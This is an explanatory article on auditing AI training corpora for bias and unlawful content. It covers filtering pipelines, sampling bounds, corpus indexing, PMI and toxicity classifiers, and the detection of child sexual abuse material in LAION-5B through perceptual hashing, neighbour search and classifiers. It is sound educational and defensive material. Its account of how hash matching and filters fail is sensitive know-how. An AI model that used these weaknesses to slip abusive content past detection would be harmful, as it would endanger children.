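# Auditing AI training data for bias and removing unlawful content: methods, legal requirements and effects on model behaviour

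## What is a corpus audit, and what counts as biased or unlawful content?

An AI model learns from a training corpus, a collection of text, images or both. The largest corpora hold billions of items, and nobody has looked at all of them. A corpus audit is a systematic check of what a corpus contains, using a method that others can assess. Auditors look mainly for bias, meaning a lopsided picture of some group of people, and for content that the law forbids someone to hold, publish or collect. Developers usually deal with such content by filtering the corpus before training, which means removing items using a rule, a list or a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories such as toxic and not toxic).

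Developers remove content for three reasons that people often confuse: holding it may be a crime, someone may have obtained it unlawfully, or the developers may expect it to make the model behave worse. Experiments can test whether content makes the model behave worse, but not whether a file is legal.

*All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026), a paper on search engines, describes auditing as a systematic, independent process that compares a dataset or algorithm with defined expectations. Developers who inspect their own data don't meet the requirement of independence. The defined expectations matter at least as much, since nobody can call a corpus skewed without saying what a balanced one would look like. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) lists the usual targets of a bias audit as uneven numbers across groups, missing populations, and proxy variables. Proxy variables are seemingly neutral features that stand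 in for sensitive ones, as a postcode can for race.

### From web crawl to training corpus

According to the Mozilla Foundation's 2024 study *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, at least 64% of 47 large language models released between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl's archives. Common Crawl is a non-profit organisation that copies public web pages and gives the copies away. Developers differ considerably in how they filter these archives.

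The Allen Institute for AI has documented the process unusually fully. It published its Olmo 3 language models with the data and code behind them, and the paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a count for each step.

| Step | What the team did | Web documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Took the text of pages from 104 Common Crawl archives, up to the end of 2024 | 252.6 billion |
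| Rule-based filtering | Dropped listed spam and adult sites, very short or long pages, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages not in English | 38.8 billion |
| Deduplication | Dropped exact copies, then near-copies, then long repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Quality filtering and mixing | Sorted pages by topic and quality, then chose how much of each to use | 3.15 billion |

About one document in eighty remained. The team trained a quality classifier to score text higher if it resembled chat logs, instruction data or plain-language explanations rather than ordinary web text. To choose the data mix, they trained many very small models on different blends, tested them on mathematics, code and general knowledge, and used the results to predict the best blend. None of these tests measured bias.

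Mixing changes the proportions of different kinds of data, so an auditor who sampled only the cleaned pool would misjudge what the model was trained on. Computer code made up about 1.5% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in Olmo's cleaned pool but 6.9% of the final mix, because the team used it about three times over.

Other developers order the steps differently. The pipeline for *CuraWeb* (2026), an English web corpus, first removed exact copies, which cut the corpus from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. It then applied a list of spam and adult sites, which removed another 5.5%. Both pipelines mostly remove repetition and junk. The Mozilla Foundation criticised popular versions of Common Crawl because their filters often target pornography and leftover menu text but leave in many other kinds of problematic content.

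An audit of the web mix used for pretraining also leaves out the data a model is trained on later. Pretraining is the first and largest stage, and Olmo's used 5.9 trillion tokens. The team then trained the model on another 100 billion tokens, richer in mathematics, code and question-and-answer text, followed by a batch of long documents. Post-training came next, with smaller datasets that shape how the model responds: example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and problems for reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for good answers. Anyone who downloads the finished model can later fine-tune it, training it further on data the original developer never saw.

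Developers of commercial models usually disclose far less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has one paragraph on training data, which lists deduplication and classification among the cleaning methods but gives no counts.

### Two kinds of bias

Representation bias means that some groups appear far more or less often in the corpus than in a stated reference population. In Common Crawl's July 2026 archive, for example, Arabic was the main language of 0.65% of pages and English of 40.6% (*The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP*, 2026). Arabic speakers make up 5.2% of internet users and English speakers 25.9%, according to International Telecommunication Union estimates cited in *Whose Facts Count?* (2026). Arabic's share of pages is therefore about an eighth of its share of users.

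*Representation Bias in Data* (2022), a survey, attributes such gaps to non-random sampling, people's choices about whether to take part, and skew in the underlying population. A model may do worse on whatever it has seen least. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, give the example of ImageNet, a widely used set of 1.2 million labelled photographs. Roughly 45% of them came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India, and a classifier trained on ImageNet was worse at recognising a "bridegroom" in pictures from Pakistan or India than in pictures from North America and Western Europe. Suresh and Guttag also point out that a group that makes up 5% of the population can appear at exactly 5% in the data and still supply too few examples for a reliable model.

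A corpus has association bias when it links a group with certain traits or roles more often than it links other groups with them, whatever each group's overall share of the corpus. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, looked for this bias in a public set of 400 million captioned images. They used software to label the perceived gender and ethnicity of the people shown, then selected every image whose caption contained one of 63 crime-related words. Men's share of those images was 57% higher than their share of the whole dataset. The share was 206% higher for people the software labelled Middle Eastern and 22% lower for people it labelled white.

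All of these numbers depend on the chosen reference. Arabic is under-represented relative to the population of internet users, but not relative to the web as it is. The web survey firm W3Techs found Arabic on 0.6% of websites in July 2026, close to its share of Common Crawl's pages, though the comparison is rough because one figure counts sites and the other counts pages. If the reference were an equal share for every language, Arabic would be over-represented, because the world has thousands of languages and each would get a small fraction of one percent.

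Associations raise the same choice. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, illustrate it with "man" and "soccer". A model may associate the two words strongly, while the association may be weaker in real-world statistics and might not exist in an ideal world. Whether the model is biased, and by how much, depends on whether it ought to match the real world or the ideal one. The crime figures from Girrbach and colleagues compare each group with its own presence in the dataset, so the implied standard is that crime words should be applied to all groups at an equal rate. The figures do not measure how the captions compare with actual crime.

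An auditor cannot determine which reference is right by measurement alone. Women held 5% of chief executive posts at Fortune 500 companies in 2018, and Suresh and Guttag ask whether an image search for "CEO" should reflect that. They call it historical bias when accurate data about the world still lead a model to produce results that people do not want. An auditor can report the 5% figure, but deciding whether it is a fault in the corpus takes a value judgement, which a good audit states openly.

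### Three kinds of unlawful content

Some material is illegal to possess. The clearest case is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which most countries forbid anyone to hold for almost any purpose. Possession itself is the offence, so a developer who downloads such a file has a legal problem even if no model is trained on it.

Other material, including some hate speech and terrorist propaganda, is illegal to publish in some countries and lawful in others. Holocaust denial, for example, is a crime in Germany but protected speech in the United States. An auditor who wants to flag such material has to know which country's law applies, but no single country's law covers a corpus that developers assemble in one country and use in many.

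A third group consists of material that is unobjectionable in itself but was obtained unlawfully, such as pirated books or personal data that the collector had no right to gather. An auditor may learn very little from the text alone, because the same novel can be in one corpus under licence and in another as a pirated copy. The auditor therefore needs a record of where each item came from. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the company's crawler respects paywalls, password protection and, "where appropriate", the robots.txt files in which site owners specify what crawlers may fetch. This information is useful, but a page without access restrictions may still contain a pirated book or a stranger's medical history.

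Whether a document containing personal data should be removed can depend on context. When the Olmo team (Ettinger and colleagues) cleaned its collection of academic PDFs, it found that searching for names and employers was too imprecise, since a conference paper and a bank statement may contain both. The team instead asked whether a document's type is one that people intend for the public, a rule that keeps the paper but removes the bank statement. Its classifiers removed 4.9% of the remaining PDFs this way. The rule is sensible for privacy, but it is the team's own and not a legal test.

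Unlawful, harmful and biased content overlap only in part. A pirated chemistry textbook is unlawful to copy but may well improve the model. A page of jokes that demean an ethnic group is harmful and biased but can be lawful in the United States. State media can bias a corpus with text that is lawful and often politely worded. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) traces state outlets in FineWeb-2, a large multilingual web corpus, and finds that in several languages with little text online, the outlets of one or a few states supply 5 to 18% of all pages. The figure for Arabic is 5.3%.

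An auditor with the right records can usually judge whether an item is lawful by looking at that item alone, but representation bias is a property of the whole collection. There is nothing wrong with a photograph of an American wedding, but a dataset can contain many of these and few of Pakistani weddings. Deleting some of the American photographs changes the proportions, but it doesn't add the Pakistani ones that nobody collected.

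### The chain of claims

The case for auditing and cleaning a corpus to improve a model rests on five claims, any of which can be false while the others are true. The claims are that the audit finds the problem, the removal works, the corpus that reaches the model changes, the model changes as a result, and that change makes people safer.

How much unsafe content an audit finds depends heavily on which classifiers it uses. For *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained image generators on corpora with different shares of unsafe images. One classifier flagged 1.2% of their pool of 7.94 million images, but discarding every image flagged by any of four classifiers removed 14.7%.

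Filtering can miss unlawful content even when developers know exactly what they want to remove. LAION, the non-profit behind LAION-400M and the larger LAION-5B, filtered for illegal content before release. It withdrew its datasets after the press reported that, according to a Stanford study, LAION-5B might still contain child sexual abuse material (CSAM) (LAION, 2023).

Withdrawing a dataset changes only the publisher's copy. For their 2025 bias audit, Girrbach and colleagues used images they had collected in September 2022, more than a year before LAION took its datasets down. A developer with an old copy could just as easily train on it. Developers can also unknowingly undo a removal by repeating a tainted source when mixing data or by adding new data in post-training.

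Changing the training data may not change the model as hoped. Suresh and Guttag imagine two engineers who each add more data on women. The first has a smile detector that fails more often on women, and the added photographs improve it. The second has a program that rates job candidates and gives women lower scores. The added data doesn't help, because the program learns from prejudiced human ratings. In the experiment by Friedrich and colleagues, removing every image that the first classifier had flagged cut the share of unsafe outputs from 20.6% to 16.6%, so most of them remained. Later fine-tuning on a small, entirely safe set of photographs raised the cleaned model's rate by 8.7 percentage points.

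Nine in ten of the prompts in that experiment were attempts to elicit unsafe images. On ordinary prompts, about 1% of images were unsafe, regardless of how much unsafe material the corpus had contained. A cleaner corpus therefore mainly protects against people who try to misuse the generator. That protection may be very valuable, but it does little to make the model safer in ordinary use.

For bias, a better score can be even weaker evidence of a better outcome. Cabello and colleagues construct a case in which southerners use the word "northern" as an insult and northerners never use it at all. A program that sorts messages by mood learns that "northern" is negative. Removing that association does nothing for northerners and makes the program misread southerners. The researchers also compared standard measures of association bias with measures of how well widely used language models serve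 different groups, and found no correlation. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) adds that bias results from one realistic use of a model are largely uncorrelated with results from another, so it is risky to infer from any single score that a model is generally safe.

After speaking with Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION stated that child sexual abuse material must be deleted immediately under Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. This duty would apply even if deleting the material did not change the pictures a model produces.

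## How can bias be measured in a corpus too large to read?

At one minute per document and 2,000 hours a year, one person would need more than 8,000 years to read a billion documents. Auditors can instead ask the makers of a corpus how they built it, read a small random sample, or run programs that search, count or score all of the text. Different methods can give very different results. For one widely used corpus, two methods gave estimates of 0.01% and 5.75% for the share of documents with toxic text (insulting, hateful or threatening language).

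### Documentation

The easiest method is to ask the people who built the corpus. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet, a standard list of questions for a dataset's makers about how they collected the data, what it contains and what it is for.

Datasheets suit small, labelled datasets better than web crawls. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) points out that many datasheet questions concern the labels on each item, which pretraining text usually lacks. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) notes that web pages often lack the information needed to describe who wrote them. It recommends documenting the metadata (such as which sites the text came from), the text itself, and the text that filters removed.

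Dodge and colleagues found a large representation bias in C4 using metadata alone. C4 is a cleaned version of Common Crawl's April 2019 archive, with 365 million documents, and was used to train the T5 language models. The team located the servers behind 175,000 randomly chosen pages and found that 51.3% of the pages were hosted in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, the Philippines 0.1%, Pakistan 0.06% and Nigeria 0.03%, although all four have tens of millions of English speakers. Server location is a rough proxy, because a Nigerian newspaper may rent space in an American data centre. The true gaps are probably smaller, but foreign hosting is unlikely to explain why the United States had more than 3,000 times as many pages as Nigeria.

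Documentation can also record an intention to reduce bias without showing a result. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes a Dutch-first corpus built mostly from curated and moderated sources, in the hope that this reduces harmful bias. That is a reasonable expectation, but someone has to measure the text to check it.

### Random samples

A human reader can recognise sarcasm, quotation and context that a program misses, and a small random sample is often enough to expose a common problem. Elazar and colleagues wrote search patterns for phone numbers, ran them on ten corpora, and checked up to 100 matches per corpus by hand. In RedPajama, a general text corpus, 94% of the matches were phone numbers, but in The Stack, a corpus of computer code, only 9% were. The raw count of 505 million for The Stack was therefore about eleven times too high.

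Samples work badly for rare problems. Suppose that a share p of all documents is bad. One random document is then clean with probability 1 − p, and n random documents are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If an auditor reads n documents and finds nothing, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean sample would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is p ≈ 3/n.

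If an auditor reads 10,000 documents and finds all of them clean, the upper bound on the share of bad documents is 0.03%, which still allows about 300,000 bad ones in a corpus of a billion. To lower the bound to 1,000 per billion, the auditor would have to read three million documents and find all of them clean. At one minute per document, that would take 25 years of full-time work.

The rule also assumes that the sample is random and that the reader recognises every bad document in it. If either assumption fails, the true number can be higher than the bound.

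### Searching the whole corpus

An index lets an auditor find every occurrence of a phrase, however rare it is. Elazar and colleagues combined a search engine with a fast counting program and ran 16 kinds of analysis on ten English corpora. About half of the documents were duplicates in both RedPajama and LAION-2B-en, the 2.3 billion captioned images in the English part of LAION-5B. The caption "Front Cover" occurs about a million times in LAION-2B-en. Duplicates matter in a bias audit because a stereotype on a page with a thousand copies is counted a thousand times.

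The main obstacle to indexing has been storage. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a search-engine index is about twice the size of the text. The suffix array used in the original infini-gram system is about six times the size of the text. A suffix array lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of "Arab women" are therefore next to each other in the list, and the program can count them by finding only the first and the last.

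Infini-gram mini stores every 32nd entry of this list, along with a compressed rearrangement of the text from which the missing entries can be reconstructed. The index is 44% as large as the text. Xu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes in 50 days on a single machine, including DCLM-baseline, a recent pretraining corpus, and three Common Crawl archives from early 2025. Counting a short phrase takes less than half a second. They estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl would take 1,200 machine-days, which is feasible for a well-funded auditor.

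Exact search finds only the strings the auditor types in. A search for listed slurs will miss a misspelt slur, or a paragraph that demeans a group in polite words.

### Counting groups

The simplest measure of representation bias is how often words for different groups occur. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) counted such words in the BabyLM corpus, which has about 100 million words of children's books, speech to children, subtitles and similar text. It also counted them in a reconstruction of the books and Wikipedia articles used to train BERT, an early language model. Male terms made up 2.07% of the BabyLM corpus and female terms 1.03%. The gap was smaller in the BERT corpus, where male terms made up 1.83% and female terms 1.30%. Terms for Muslims were four times as frequent in the BERT corpus as in the BabyLM corpus.

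Such counts depend on the word list, and many words for groups have other meanings. "Black" is among the 500 most common words in LAION-2B-en, where captions often use it to describe objects. Elazar and colleagues reduced this problem in their analysis of race by searching for combinations such as a racial term followed by "man", "woman" or "people", but they missed people whom the text describes in any other way.

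Even a correct count of mentions does not detect association bias, because a corpus could mention women and men equally often and still present the women mainly as victims or assistants.

### Word association scores

To measure association bias, an auditor compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance. A common score is pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

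If the auditor counts by sentence, p(x) is the share of sentences that contain the word x, p(y) the share that contain y, and p(x, y) the share that contain both. If the two words were unrelated, p(x, y) would equal p(x) p(y) and the PMI would be log 1 = 0. A positive score means the words occur together more often than chance would predict, and a negative score means less often.

Take an invented corpus of one million sentences, of which 1,000 contain "nurse". The logarithms below have base 2.

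| Word | Sentences with the word | Also with "nurse" | Expected by chance | PMI with "nurse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | 100,000 | 300 | 100 | log₂ 3 = 1.58 |
| he | 200,000 | 150 | 200 | log₂ 0.75 = −0.42 |

For "she", p(x, y) is 0.0003 and p(x) p(y) is 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001, so the ratio is 3. In the raw counts, "nurse" appears with "she" twice as often as with "he". But "he" is twice as common in this corpus, and PMI corrects for that. The PMI scores differ by 2, so a sentence with "she" is 2² = 4 times as likely to contain "nurse" as one with "he".

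PMI is unreliable for rare words. A word that occurs only once in this corpus, in a sentence with "she", gets a PMI of log₂ 10 = 3.32, twice the score of "nurse". PMI also counts "she is a nurse" and "she sued the nurse" the same way. And it compares the corpus with what would be expected if gender and nursing were unrelated, not with the actual share of nurses who are women.

A related method measures the tone of the words around a group's name. Dodge and colleagues counted the positive and negative words in every C4 paragraph that contained "Jewish" or "Arab". Of these words, 73.2% were positive near "Jewish" and 65.7% near "Arab", a gap of 7.5 percentage points. The gap was 4.5 points in *New York Times* articles, and there was none in articles from Al Jazeera. A single figure for a corpus can therefore hide large differences between its sources, and a developer could change the figure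 by changing the mix of sources.

Tone measurements also depend on which text is scored. Elazar and colleagues averaged the tone of whole sentences and found it neutral or weakly positive for most demographic terms, although sentences with "black" were more negative in every corpus. The creators of the Pile, one of the ten corpora, had earlier scored only the words that appear most often with each term, and found weak negativity for most terms. Both methods are defensible, so an auditor who reports only one should explain the choice.

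An association in the text also doesn't always carry over to the model. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that PMI in samples of DCLM and the Pile correlates with stereotyped preferences in models trained on them. But *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) found that 21 of 32 significant associations in a medical language model contradicted the counts in its corpus.

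### Classifiers for toxic text

Word counts miss hostility expressed in ordinary words, so auditors also use classifiers trained on examples labelled by people. Elazar and colleagues compared a classifier with a list of offensive terms on the same corpora. The classifier, trained on 200,000 examples from Wikipedia and Twitter, scored each sentence separately. The team counted a document as toxic if the classifier flagged even one sentence.

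| Corpus | Median length in tokens | Toxic by classifier | Toxic by word list |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText (web pages) | 634 | 16.47% | 13.8% |
| C4 (web pages) | 227 | 5.75% | 0.01% |
| peS2o (academic papers) | 4,582 | 9.56% | 17.0% |
| LAION-2B-en (image captions) | 10 | 1.09% | 0.89% |

A word-list audit flags very little of C4 because the dataset's makers had already removed every document that contained a word from a blocklist, a list of banned words. For the same reason, a developer who filters a corpus with one tool and then audits it with a similar one will get a reassuring result regardless of what remains in the text.

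The figure for academic papers is also suspect, because scholarship is unlikely to be the most toxic writing of the four. Medical and social research contains many words that also appear on lists of offensive terms, and long documents have more chances to trigger a flag. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless sentence in 1,000 will flag about 1% of harmless documents with 10 sentences and 18% of those with 200. Toxicity rates are therefore hard to compare between corpora with documents of different lengths.

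Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, tested three hate-speech detectors on the same web pages. They randomly sampled 1% of the files in Common Crawl's archive from November and December 2020 and filtered the pages by language, which left 5.8 million. A neural network trained on social media posts flagged 5.24% of the pages, a simpler statistical classifier flagged 4.02%, and a list of hateful words and phrases flagged 6.38%.

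The detectors picked out different kinds of page, so their similar totals are less reassuring than they look. The word list found racial slurs, while the statistical classifier also found debates about racial supremacy and racist conspiracy theories. Many of the neural network's hits were pornographic pages that mentioned violence against particular ethnic groups. The word list's total also depends on how many listed terms a page must contain to be counted. Luccioni and Viviano required at least three. The share would have been 17.78% if they had required one, and 1.16% if they had required ten.

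They also checked whether a common quality filter would have removed these pages. The filter scores a page by how closely its text resembles a high-quality source such as Wikipedia. It worked fairly well for pornography. Only 0.08% of pages in the best-scoring third had ten or more sexual terms, compared with 1.98% in the worst-scoring third. It did almost nothing for hate speech, which the neural network flagged in 5.77% of pages in the best third and 5.66% in the worst. A developer therefore can't assume that a filter for well-written text will also remove hateful text.

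### Does a larger dataset contain more hate?

Some AI developers have argued that errors in web data matter less as a dataset grows. In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) tested whether the proportion of hateful text stays the same as a dataset grows, by comparing captions in LAION-400M with those in LAION-2B-en, which is more than five times as large. They drew 100,000 captions from each of the 32 files in LAION-400M and the 128 files in LAION-2B-en, for totals of 3.2 million and 12.8 million.

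A classifier gave every caption three scores between 0 and 1, for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech. The team counted a caption if any of its scores exceeded 0.5. The share was 0.298% in the smaller dataset (95% confidence interval 0.292% to 0.304%) and 0.344% in the larger one (0.341% to 0.347%). The paper reports an increase of nearly 12%, a cautious figure that compares the top of the first interval with the bottom of the second. The central estimates differ by about 15%. The larger dataset also had the higher rate at every other cutoff the team tried.

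Sampling error can't explain the difference between the two datasets, but that doesn't show that growth itself was the cause. LAION had selected images using a program that scores how well a caption fits its picture, and it lowered the minimum score from 0.30 to 0.28 for the larger dataset. Birhane and colleagues mention this change as a possible explanation, and also suggest that LAION may have drawn on lower-quality parts of Common Crawl as it expanded. Separating these effects would require building datasets of different sizes with identical rules.

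The confidence intervals also leave out mistakes by the classifier. If it wrongly flagged 3 in every 1,000 harmless captions, those errors could produce the entire 0.298%. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the audit, lists some captions with their scores. A joke that begs the reader to tell a man to burn his trousers scored 0.517 for aggression, just enough to count. The comparison between the datasets is more reliable than either percentage, provided that the classifier makes mistakes equally often in both.

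Applying the rate of flagged captions in LAION-400M to LAION-2B-en would have predicted at most 7.1 million flagged captions, but the audit's direct sample of LAION-2B-en implies at least 7.9 million. A new version of a corpus therefore needs its own audit, even if it comes from the same source. The audit also checked the captions of images that LAION's own safety classifier, which looks only at images, had rated safe. About 0.24% of these captions were probably hateful, and some described sexual violence against women next to an inoffensive picture.

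### Checking the tools against people

The best test of an automated measure is to have people read what it flagged and what it passed. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, did this with 102,727 English documents from a 2024 Common Crawl archive. They ran two word lists and two classifiers that developers have used to filter pretraining data, and had two annotators judge 500 sentences. The annotators would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged.

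The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the programs disagreed, so this is not an error rate for the web as a whole. They also asked annotators whether a sentence should be removed, given the harms of keeping and removing it, so an annotator could find a sentence offensive and still want to keep it. The annotators disagreed with each other on 15% of the sentences, so human judgement is not a fixed standard. Even so, the result is a strong reason not to assume that flagged text is harmful.

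The filters also missed some toxic text. A separate safety model, which rates text against a longer list of harms, put 2,948 sentences that had passed all four filters into its category for toxic and demeaning content. That model makes mistakes too, but an auditor who relied only on the filters would not have looked at those sentences.

Classifiers can add their own bias. Birhane and colleagues cite research in which classifiers trained on standard hate-speech datasets labelled tweets in African American English as abusive far more often than other tweets. In a corpus audit, this error makes Black authors appear to write more toxic documents. If developers then delete what the classifier flagged, they remove those authors' writing.

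Most of these tools are also built for English, and Dodge and colleagues warn that many of their analyses might not carry over to other languages. Infini-gram mini can search text in any script, but the auditor still needs suitable words to search for. Some methods have no direct equivalent in some languages. Turkish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", so an auditor can't compare the two pronouns' PMI with "nurse" and would have to use names or words such as "woman" instead.

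For smaller languages there may be no classifier. *GlotCC* (2024) describes a web corpus of minority languages whose pages are labeled using lists of websites instead of by judging the text. One list covers 3.5 million adult sites. The corpus keeps pages from those sites, mainly because the lists include harmless sites by mistake. It also has a label for religious sites, because almost all web text in some of these languages is religious, but the paper acknowledges that this label misses a lot, especially non-Christian text. An auditor who wants to know, say, how such a corpus portrays women may have to ask a speaker of the language to read a random sample. At a minute per page, 10,000 pages would take about a month of full-time work.

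## How is child sexual abuse material found and removed?

Auditors look for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) using programs that compare images with lists of known abuse images or estimate what an image shows. They then pass the results to one of the few organisations that are allowed to check them. Viewing a random sample wouldn't work, because most auditors can't lawfully view CSAM and it is too rare to find that way. In LAION-5B, researchers found about one suspected entry per 1.8 million.

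### Matching known images

Child protection organisations keep databases of images that their analysts have identified as abuse. They share hashes, short codes computed from the files, so a developer can recognise a listed image without viewing it or needing a copy for comparison.

A cryptographic hash, such as MD5 or SHA-1, is the same for every exact copy of a file, and two different files practically never share one by chance. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash. Websites routinely resize and compress the pictures users upload, so each altered copy gets a new hash that may not be on any list.

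Perceptual hashes solve much of this problem because pictures that look alike get similar hashes. The best known is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009. Such programs typically shrink the picture to a standard size and record features such as how brightness changes across it. To compare two pictures, they calculate the distance between the hashes and report a match if it is below a threshold. A higher threshold catches more altered copies but also flags more unrelated pictures.

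Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, tested PhotoDNA on about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. At a matching threshold of 150, it missed 24.1% of the matches between pictures that look the same to a person, and it wrongly matched one pair of different pictures. At 175, it missed 17.8% and made 32 false matches. The European Commission has repeated an estimate that PhotoDNA wrongly flags no more than one image in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced this figure to a 2019 report by Farid that doesn't explain how it was derived.

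One false match among 200,000 photographs is one in about 20 billion pairs. An auditor who checks a billion images against ten million hashes makes ten million billion comparisons, which would produce 500,000 false matches at that rate. This estimate is very rough because it extrapolates from a single error, and portraits of faces probably resemble each other more than most web images do. The researchers had asked organisations with access to real abuse images to help with a test, but had received no positive response by the time they submitted the paper.

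### Looking for unknown images

Hash matching only finds images that someone has already reported. To find others, an auditor can search for the nearest neighbours of a confirmed match, which are the entries with the most similar embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers an image model uses to represent what a picture shows, so pictures of similar things have similar embeddings.

MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* gives figures for one part of LAION-5B. A neighbour search starting from 27 confirmed matches produced 2,773 candidates, of which 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA recognised 88 of these, or 4.5%, a far higher rate than one in 1.8 million. The 88 hits were copies of 43 different images, all already in PhotoDNA's database. In this case, the neighbour search therefore helped mainly by showing the researchers where else to use PhotoDNA.

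A classifier can flag an abuse image even if no one has reported it and it doesn't resemble any known image. Thorn, a child safety non-profit, makes such a classifier, and OpenAI (2026) published a model card (a technical description) for its own classifier in November.

The difficulty with classifiers is that illegal images are so rare. As an illustration with invented rates, take a dataset of 5.85 billion images, the size of LAION-5B. Suppose that one in a million of these images is illegal, and that a classifier catches 99% of illegal images and wrongly flags 0.1% of legal ones.

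| | Images in the dataset | Images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal | 5,850 | about 5,800 |
| Legal | about 5.85 billion | about 5.85 million |

The classifier labels 99.9% of images correctly, but only about one in 1,000 of the images it flags is illegal. At ten seconds per image, one person working full-time would need eight years to check the flagged images.

How much false positives matter depends on the auditor's purpose. A developer who only wants a clean corpus can delete everything flagged and lose 0.1% of the data. *MONET* (2026), an image dataset, used this approach for sexual content in general. It dropped every image that any of three classifiers flagged, which removed 1.19 million images, or about 1% of the collection. But investigators trying to find victims and offenders can do little with a list on which 999 of 1,000 entries are mistakes.

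### Who may confirm a match

In the United States, viewing, searching for or possessing CSAM, even by accident, is a federal crime, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). Most American institutions therefore can't verify what their tools find. Two researchers at Purdue University can do this because local police have deputised them and they work in a secure law enforcement facility.

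Other researchers send their findings abroad. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity, is allowed to view and verify suspected images and report them to the authorities. In Britain, the Internet Watch Foundation is allowed to search for, download and hold such images under an agreement with the Crown Prosecution Service.

American online service providers must report apparent CSAM once they become aware of it, but they have no duty to look for it. Reports go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearinghouse that Congress set up. A report does not confirm that the material is CSAM, and some cases remain unresolved even after an expert has reviewed them, for example because the person's age is unclear.

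### LAION-5B

LAION-5B consisted of 5.85 billion links to images, along with captions and other information. LAION did not distribute the images, so anyone training a model on the dataset had to download them from the original websites.

LAION tried to filter out illegal images. *LAION-400-Million Open Dataset* (Schuhmann, 2021) describes the filter for the earlier dataset, and LAION later cited the same description when it defended LAION-5B. The filter used CLIP, the OpenAI program that LAION also used to score how well captions fit their images. It compared each image with a list of category names and tagged images closest to sexual categories as unsafe or unsure. LAION then dropped tagged images if their captions or contents suggested children, but it did not use hash lists.

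The second step never examined sexual images that the first step had missed. LAION checked 3,456 entries of LAION-400M by hand and found 12 sexual images, eight of which the filter had missed. Twelve images are too few to give a precise error rate, but missing eight of them is a poor result. LAION's own paper, *LAION-5B* (2022), called automated filters "far from perfect".

In August 2022, someone gave an early warning by reporting a suspicious entry to Hugging Face, a site that hosted the dataset. A LAION engineer replied seven months later that the link was dead and that the team had removed it anyway.

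David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory began systematically checking AI training data for child sexual abuse material in September 2023, after an outside tip. He combined perceptual hashes, cryptographic hashes, nearest-neighbour search and classifiers (Thiel, 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*). He explained the procedure in an interview with Hendrix (2023, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*).

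1. Thiel took the links that LAION's own filter had rated most likely to be unsafe and sent them to Microsoft's PhotoDNA service, which fetched and checked the images. The service handled about five links a second, so checking all of LAION-5B would have taken 37 years.
2. The Canadian centre examined the hits and sorted out mistakes. This mattered for the next step, because a stray photograph of a toaster would have led the search to more toasters.
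3. A nearest-neighbour search around the confirmed images produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates, which went through PhotoDNA in turn.
4. Thorn's classifier scored images that PhotoDNA had not recognised, and the Canadian centre received the links with the highest scores.
5. Finally, Thiel compared a list of cryptographic hashes from NCMEC with the file fingerprints stored in the dataset's metadata.

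The Stanford study found 3,226 suspected entries in LAION-5B, and outside experts validated 1,008 of them. No one at Stanford viewed any of the abuse images, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, and the team reported the links to NCMEC and the Canadian centre. 404 Media reported the study's conclusion that anyone who had downloaded the dataset's images, even in late 2023, probably possessed thousands of illegal ones. The legal position of people who held only the links was less clear.

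#### Why Stanford called its count too low

Thiel called the study's result "inherently a significant undercount". Hash lists are incomplete, and Thiel had concentrated on images that an imperfect filter had rated unsafe. About 30% of the links Thiel checked were also dead, but someone who had downloaded the dataset earlier could still have the images. If the dead links had led to CSAM as often as the live ones, the true number would be about 43% higher. It could be higher still, because hosts are especially likely to take down abuse images. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the total might be two to five times what the study found.

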